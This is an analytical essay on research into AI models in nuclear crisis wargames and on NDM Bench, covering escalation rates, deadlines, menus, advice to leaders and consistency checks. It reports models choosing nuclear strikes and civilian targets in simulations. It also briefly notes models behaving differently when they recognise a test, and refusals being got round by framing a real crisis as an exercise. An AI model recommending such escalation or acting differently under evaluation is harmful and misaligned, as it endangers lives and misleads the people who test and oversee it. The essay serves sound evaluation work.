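The absence of concessions is more striking, because random players would have conceded in 27% of their choices. But the rules discouraged concessions. Territory was zero-sum, so no compromise could leave both sides better off, and a side that gave way while the other advanced lost ground. The players' scenario descriptions also presented backing down or losing as disastrous. A human player who wanted to win might not have conceded much either.

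### What deadlines changed

Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others had no deadline of their own and could run for up to 40 turns. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
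| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 usually held back and slowly lost when there was no deadline, but it reached the level of nuclear use in every game that had one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not predict the change.

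The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference, there would still be about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in its eight deadline games. The chance of all four of Claude's losses falling in its deadline games is about the same, but this is not independent evidence, because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2.

The larger difficulty is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, each side read that its opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, each side read that defeat would mean the end of its government and that it must consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds in which the program did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back even in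 the first-strike scenario. That suggests the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious, so evaluators should vary the time pressure and the stakes before they describe a model as restrained.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, and that enough pressure can overcome this effect. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose the highest escalation level, and it described even its heaviest strikes as limited to military targets. This fits his explanation, but only OpenAI has the training details needed to check it.

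### Crises in which the models found ways out

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put models in charge of two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute, and expected the same result. In the first set-up, the nations carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides ended the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms, and nuclear war followed.

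League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players set their own goals in the first two set-ups, and in all three they described their moves in their own words rather than picking from a menu. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation, not the models' disposition. They say they ran each set-up only a few times and cannot tell which difference mattered.

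A few runs can still rule out a very high rate of nuclear use. If the chance of nuclear use were 95% in every game, three games in a row without it would occur only about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). Three such games would therefore be good evidence that the true rate in that set-up was lower. But they would be compatible with any rate up to about 63%, and they would not show why the rate was lower.

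### Three explanations and an experiment to separate them

The oldest explanation is that models learn to escalate from the text they train on. Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but said this needed testing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops the argument further. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and the records of those meetings seldom reach a training set.

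This alone doesn't explain why models avoid war in one set-up and start one in another, since changing the game doesn't change a model's training data. It might still explain why a model told to win turns to nuclear weapons rather than mediation.

The other two explanations concern the game. A goal such as winning the dispute may make escalation the sensible choice, and a menu may suggest actions that a model would not have thought of. A third of the options in Payne's menu were nuclear. The existing evidence on goals and menus is very uneven:

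| | No goal set by the researchers | Goal of prevailing |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the player's own words | League and Dawson, first two set-ups: no war | League and Dawson, third set-up: nuclear war |
| Moves from a menu | Little tested | Payne: nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |

Payne's tournament differs from the first two set-ups in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The third set-up is more helpful because it shows that models can start a nuclear war without a menu, though a menu might still make nuclear war more likely.

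A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the possible causes, could separate them. It would need two versions of each factor:

- Each side either has no stated goal or has orders to settle the dispute on its terms.
- It either writes its own moves or picks them from a menu.
- The model is either a copy with extra training on how countries have ended crises and accepted defeats, or a copy with the same amount of extra training on unrelated text.

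This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the game. All eight would have the same crisis, number of turns, deadline and rules for gaining territory. People who did not know which version they were reading would match each written move to the nearest option on the menu, so that the same rules could determine its effect. The researchers would also name their main measure in advance, such as the share of games with an actual nuclear strike.

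With 100 games of each version, the researchers could compare 400 games with a goal to 400 without one, which would measure the goal's effect to within about seven percentage points. The factors may also reinforce each other. For example, a goal might raise nuclear use from 5% to 50% when players write their own moves, but from 10% to 95% when they choose from a menu. The researchers could measure the difference between those two effects only to within about 14 points, and would need four times as many games to measure it to within seven.

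Extra training is an imperfect test of the first explanation because it would show whether more text about restraint changes a model's behavior, not how the original text affected it. Retraining a large model from scratch on different text would be a better test but far more expensive.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) is a useful precedent because it varies only the language of the instructions. Nine models received the same scripted history of nine rounds between two imaginary countries and chose only the tenth move. Since the history was fixed, any difference in that move came from the language and not from earlier choices. The same method would greatly reduce the computation needed for the factorial experiment, though it would not show whether the models would have reached that crisis on their own.

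The answer would help people decide what to fix. If goals cause most of the escalation, officials need to be careful about what they tell a model to achieve. If menus do, the designers of a decision aid should include some ways to back down. If the training text is responsible, neither precaution will be enough, and developers will have to change the training.

### What makes a wargame valid

Even a clear result from this experiment would apply to a real crisis only as far as the game is valid. Validity can mean that the game resembles reality, that its results match those of human players, or that it predicts real behavior.

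Resemblance is the easiest to check because specialists can inspect the game and say what is missing. Payne's game included uncertainty, bluffing and accidents, but its leaders had no cabinet to persuade and measured success in territory. Cohen (2026) adds in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that human players forget things, hold grudges and care about survival in ways that models do not. Resemblance is weak evidence by itself, however, because a game can look realistic and still lead players to the wrong decisions.

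Lamparth's experiment tested whether models agreed with human players, which is a better check, but those players were also in a game and knew that nobody would die. Panda and Reddie report anecdotal evidence that people in wargames, like governments in public, overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model that imitated such players perfectly would overstate it too.

Officials most need predictions, but nobody can test predictions about nuclear war. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that people behave more realistically in wargames than in surveys, but he gives no figures. Researchers could collect figures by running wargames of a border clash or sanctions dispute that has just begun, then comparing the players' choices with what the governments do over the next few months.

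It is easier to test whether a simulation predicts how a model will behave, because people already use models for real work. Testers could compare a model's recommendations in simulated supply shortages with its recommendations in real ones. If these often differed, testers would have little reason to trust a simulated nuclear crisis as a guide to how the model would behave in a real one.

Panda and Reddie see a wargame as a way of studying human judgment, so they think that games between models are not really wargames. They consider the discussion after a game, in which players explain their reasoning, as valuable as the result, and so call it a "category error" to treat a wargame as a search for the best strategy. Games between models provide data on models but very little evidence of how people would handle a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios,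 help human red teams and analyze transcripts.

This is a good objection to some of Payne's conclusions. He presents his results as evidence about theories of deterrence and calls such simulations a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but three models that never made a concession are poor stand-ins for Kennedy and Khrushchev. The objection is much weaker when researchers use simulations to test whether a particular model is safe to use, because then the model itself is what they should be studying. Panda and Reddie accept this use of simulations.

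Games can also be useful even if they predict nothing, because they can reveal failures that nobody had considered. Rautenbach cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

A single game between models can also show that a cautious model will launch a nuclear strike under some conditions. This is useful to know if real users might create similar conditions. Officials will certainly face deadlines and will often tell a model what they want to achieve, so those two triggers deserve attention. A scoring rule that rewards the more aggressive side is less likely to exist outside a game. A game without failures proves much less, especially since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

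### Playing a leader and advising one

A leader asking a language model for advice on whether to launch nuclear weapons is a more realistic worry than a leader letting the model decide, which no government has proposed. Most of these studies did not test models as advisers. Rivera, Payne, and League and Dawson all had models play countries or their leaders, whose choices took effect at once. Lamparth came closer by having models play presidential advisers, but each model imitated a group of human experts instead of giving its own advice, and no real person had to decide whether to follow the advice.

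A model might behave quite differently as an adviser than as a simulated leader. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a game. A model that uses nuclear weapons freely in a game might therefore refuse to discuss them with a general. An official might also get around the refusal, deliberately or not, by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

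The effect of bad advice also depends on how often people follow it. In the undergraduate thesis on imaginary North Korean crises, advice from a previously reliable AI raised the share of participants who launched from 8.8% to 31.4%. If an adviser wrongly recommended a strike in one crisis in ten, and leaders responded as those participants did, the chance of a launch would rise by

0.1 × (31.4 − 8.8) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

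A game in which the model plays the leader can at best help estimate the first number, the rate of bad recommendations, and provides no information about the second. Rivera and colleagues warned that busy officials might come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. Its behavior as a leader would then be a better guide to the risk.

The most relevant evidence on military advice is about targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's simulation to test models that might one day propose courses of action to commanders. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six nations in an air conflict, in 30 runs of 14 turns. Of the 30 options, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as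 hospitals.

Gemini attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%. Deliberate attacks on civilian targets violate the laws of war. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or mixed targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who consulted a model throughout a long crisis might therefore get worse advice toward the end, and a single-question test would not reveal this.

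These percentages depend on the length of the game. Six nations each made three choices a turn for 14 turns, or 252 choices per run. Players choosing at random would have averaged 42 attacks on civilian targets per run, while Gemini averaged 0.9 and Llama about 3.5. The models clearly avoided such targets, but not reliably enough for a commander to approve their proposals without checking them. The study also had no human comparison, and Drinkall notes that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression.

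The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates, because all three played the same game. An army choosing between these versions of Gemini and Llama would have had some reason to prefer Gemini. But the models were choosing actions for a nation, as with nuclear decisions, so the study is only indirect evidence about what they would recommend to an officer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests a model's policy choices more broadly, covering proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

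Researchers need human players to measure the effect of advice. Rautenbach recommends experimental wargames in which some teams have an AI adviser and others do not, with everything else the same. A third group should receive the same advice from a human analyst, a comparison that the thesis lacked.

Such games are expensive, and small ones can detect only large effects. If Lamparth's 48 teams had split evenly between having an AI adviser and having none, the difference in how often they chose to escalate would have had a margin of error of up to about 28 percentage points. Researchers could first run thousands of cheap games between models to find the goals, deadlines and menus of options that produce the worst recommendations, and then use their few human teams to test whether people follow those recommendations.

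## A nuclear-policy benchmark without an answer key

Researchers can change one detail of a crisis at a time more easily with separate questions than in a wargame. On December 3, 2026, Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, released a set of such questions, the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (NDM Bench). It has no answer key because nobody knows the right choice in most nuclear crises, and experts can disagree sharply about it.

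### How the benchmark works

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on published research and databases of past crises. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 are split evenly among arms control, proliferation (whether a state should build nuclear weapons) and non-proliferation (how strongly to act against another state's nuclear program). Other specialists reviewed every scenario.

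Each scenario is a template. In one, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers fill in the countries, such as the United States and China, and may add sentences that raise the pressure. Unlike in Payne's tournament, the model is an adviser, not a leader. In escalation scenarios it recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The templates produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each one five times:

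9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the paper behind the release, reports these results, sorted here by how often each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use:

| Model | Nuclear option in a crisis | Same answer in all five runs (escalation) | Declined arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 37% | 52% |
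| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 72% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 41% |

Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its responses.

GLM and ERNIE answered the same prompts, and their rates are 15 percentage points apart. Whatever the right rate is, at least one model must be off by 7.5 points or more, but without an answer key, the benchmark can't show which.

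The models' advice in a crisis also poorly predicted their advice on other subjects. Gemini recommended no escalation most often (58%), but it declined arms control almost as often as GLM. The models barely differed on proliferation, since all of them advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

The arms control figures depend partly on models having only two choices, to cooperate or not. In a follow-up test on 17 scenarios, the researchers added "None of the above" and asked for an alternative. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A model that declined in the main test might therefore have cooperated on different terms. In the escalation scenarios, models rejected the listed options in only 12 of 64 responses.

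The paper's worked example for non-proliferation also seems to swap two labels, calling a military operation "no intervention" and taking no action "high intervention". If the scoring contained the same error, the results for that scenario would be reversed. The researchers have released their prompts and responses, so outsiders can check.

### Asking the same question five times

On average, the models gave five identical answers to only 43% of the escalation prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives its usual answer with the same probability p every time. The chance of getting it five times in a row is p⁵, so

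p = 0.43^(1/5) ≈ 0.84

Someone who asked only once would get a different answer about 16% of the time, or roughly one time in six.

But p can't be the same for every prompt. If it were 0.84 throughout, at least four of the five answers would match on about 83% of prompts, but the actual figure was 67%. A mixture of stable and unstable prompts fits better. If a model always gives the same answer to a third of the prompts, and gives its usual answer 70% of the time on the rest, all five answers will match on about 45% of prompts and at least four on about 70%. An official who asked once would not know whether the prompt was stable or one where the model departs from its usual answer three times in ten.

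Repeating a prompt helps to find the model's usual answer. On the unstable prompts in this example, the most common of five answers would still differ from the usual one up to 16% of the time, and the most common of 25 answers up to 2%. But the usual answer may be a bad one. Gemini was by far the most stable model in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

Some of the disagreements were serious. On 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of them, and those prompts produced 78% of its nuclear answers. Much of its high rate of nuclear answers therefore came from inconsistency rather than a settled preference.

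The five runs were not strictly identical, because the options appeared in a new random order each time. Order made little difference overall in the escalation scenarios but more in arms control, where Llama chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. If a fraction f of its answers depended only on position and the rest ignored it, then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.65

which gives f = 0.3. The researchers do not consider such order effects a major concern. That is fair for the averages, since random ordering cancels the effect, but a user who asks once gets one order and has no such protection.

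### Pressure and the choice of country

The researchers also tested two sets of added sentences in the escalation scenarios. Both warned of a threat to the state's survival, but one then raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike and the other a tactical one. The strategic version increased the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. The tactical version had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

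Such a change may be reasonable, because a warning that the country's survival is at stake is new information that a good adviser might respond to. But some officials' support for a nuclear strike is hardly evidence about the enemy, so a model that changed its advice for that reason alone would seem too deferential. The researchers never used either kind of sentence on its own, so their results can't separate the two effects.

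The country receiving the advice mattered more. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, which had the lowest rate. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions that the benchmark cannot show whether such differences are biases or legitimate differences between the scenarios. Countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the follow-up test, a quarter of the responses advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The researchers have no neutral standard for calling a difference a bias.

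A third possibility is that a model answered with what it expected a country to do, although the prompts asked what the country should do. Researchers could check by asking the two questions separately. They could also replace "North Korea" with an unnamed state that has the same arsenal, doctrine and conventional forces. If the rate stayed near 31%, those facts would explain most of the gap. If it fell to 12%, the name would matter more, though the name might stand for relevant facts that the description left out.

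The pattern may also depend on the questions. In an earlier foreign-policy benchmark from the same institute, all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. The two benchmarks tested different models on different decisions, so both results may be correct. But neither shows that AI models generally favor restraint for one group of countries.

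### Catching a model in a contradiction

Repeated runs can show that a model is unstable. If the model gives probabilities, testers can also prove that some of its answers are wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for AI systems whose decisions people cannot check directly.

The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. If a model gives a 20% chance of a US nuclear test explosion by the end of 2027 and a 15% chance by the end of 2029, testers know immediately that at least one number is wrong.

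Fluri and colleagues tried such checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% on 53% of the questions, compared with 11% for GPT-4. The researchers also asked the models to forecast quantities that can only move one way over time, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Serious violations fell from 42% with GPT-3.5 to 16% with GPT-4. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, they fell only from 69% to 59%.

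Highly capable systems can fail these checks too. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, but rotating or mirroring the board, which should make no difference, once changed its estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Such failures were rare in random positions, but a targeted search found up to nine times as many. Testers who only sample scenarios at random may therefore miss most of an adviser's worst contradictions.

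*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. Suppose a model puts a 60% chance on a ceasefire holding and a 60% chance on it failing. Those forecasts imply that 60 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the ceasefire holds, and also for one that pays $1 if it fails. A trader who sells both bets at that price receives $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The study used a version in which prices move as the trader bets, and counted a failure when the profit was at least as large as the profit from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on more than half of the pairs of an event and its opposite.

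One of the ten checks suits nuclear risk particularly well:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

If an adviser gives a 10% chance of a crisis this year and a 5% chance of nuclear use in such a crisis, it must give a 0.5% chance of both. If it gives 2% instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and evaluators can tell this without waiting for a crisis.

### Whether consistent models are more accurate

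Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with error on questions that had since been resolved. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The conditional check in the formula predicted error best, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The check on an event and its opposite was unreliable, with correlations from −0.36 to 0.67.

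These figures come from a small set of forecasters, and the relationship is partly due to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate. Making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A useless forecaster that answers 50% to every question still passes several of the checks.

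Results for newer models are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were very consistent about the possible outcomes of a single event. Models have more trouble staying consistent across separate questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it about an event and its opposite separately. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 points. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examined systems that combine several models. In one example, the models separately gave probabilities of 16%, 44% and 11% for three mutually exclusive outcomes about global health emergencies declared in 2026, which total 71%. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026.

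Training can reduce some contradictions between forecasts while increasing others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on the outcomes of real events. Most of its inconsistencies shrank, but those between its forecasts for an event and for the event's opposite grew by 46% on the betting measure. Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. A simpler method using a language model without that training removed every contradiction the study measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

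### A consistent adviser that is wrong

Suppose that a rival has dispersed its bombers, and that there is really a 10% chance that it is preparing an attack. The first adviser always gives an 80% chance of an attack and a 20% chance of an exercise, however the official words the question. The second gives a 25% chance of an attack and an 85% chance of an exercise, which add up to 110%. The first passes the check and the second fails. But the expected Brier scores for their forecasts of an attack, where lower is better, are

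First adviser: 0.1 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.58

Second adviser: 0.1 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.25² ≈ 0.11

The contradictory adviser is much more accurate. The first adviser could be perfectly consistent because it applies the same false assumption every time, such as the KGB's belief that a much stronger United States would be tempted to attack.

More consistency checks would not solve this. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that a set of probabilities allows no guaranteed loss if and only if it fits some coherent set of beliefs, though those beliefs need not be true. A model that also makes consistent choices acts as if it had definite beliefs and goals, but Andrews warns that "both could be terrible".

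Stability has the same weakness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that AI agents were 82% to 87% accurate on tasks where they repeated the same steps and 41% to 65% accurate on tasks where their steps varied. But on hard tasks the relationship reversed for three of the four models. Advice in a nuclear crisis is probably closer to the hard tasks, so officials should not treat a repeated answer as likely to be right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

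The checks also assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome. An adviser might give a 30% chance of war if leaders ignore its warning and 5% if they act on it. These forecasts are consistent, but they would look contradictory if the tester didn't specify which response to assume. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle such cases, which are normal in a crisis.

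### What the benchmark's makers recommend

Scale AI recommends five practices for testing models on national-security questions that have no correct answer:

- Repeat each prompt across several runs.
- Randomize the order of the options.
- Report results for each subject area and scenario as well as overall averages.
- Vary the country, the framing and the context.
- Check whether the options leave out answers that models would give.

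It adds that following them "would not, on its own, show that a model is ready" to inform national-security decisions. A model could pass by giving the same reckless advice every time.

The researchers also want experts to answer the same scenarios, which would show whether models disagree more than people do. If experts recommended nuclear options 5% of the time, GLM's 23% would need an explanation, although the experts could be wrong too. The results apply only to the model versions tested, in English, with no documents or tools. A government would probably give a model its own instructions and intelligence reports, and either could change the advice, so the government would need to repeat the tests on the complete system.
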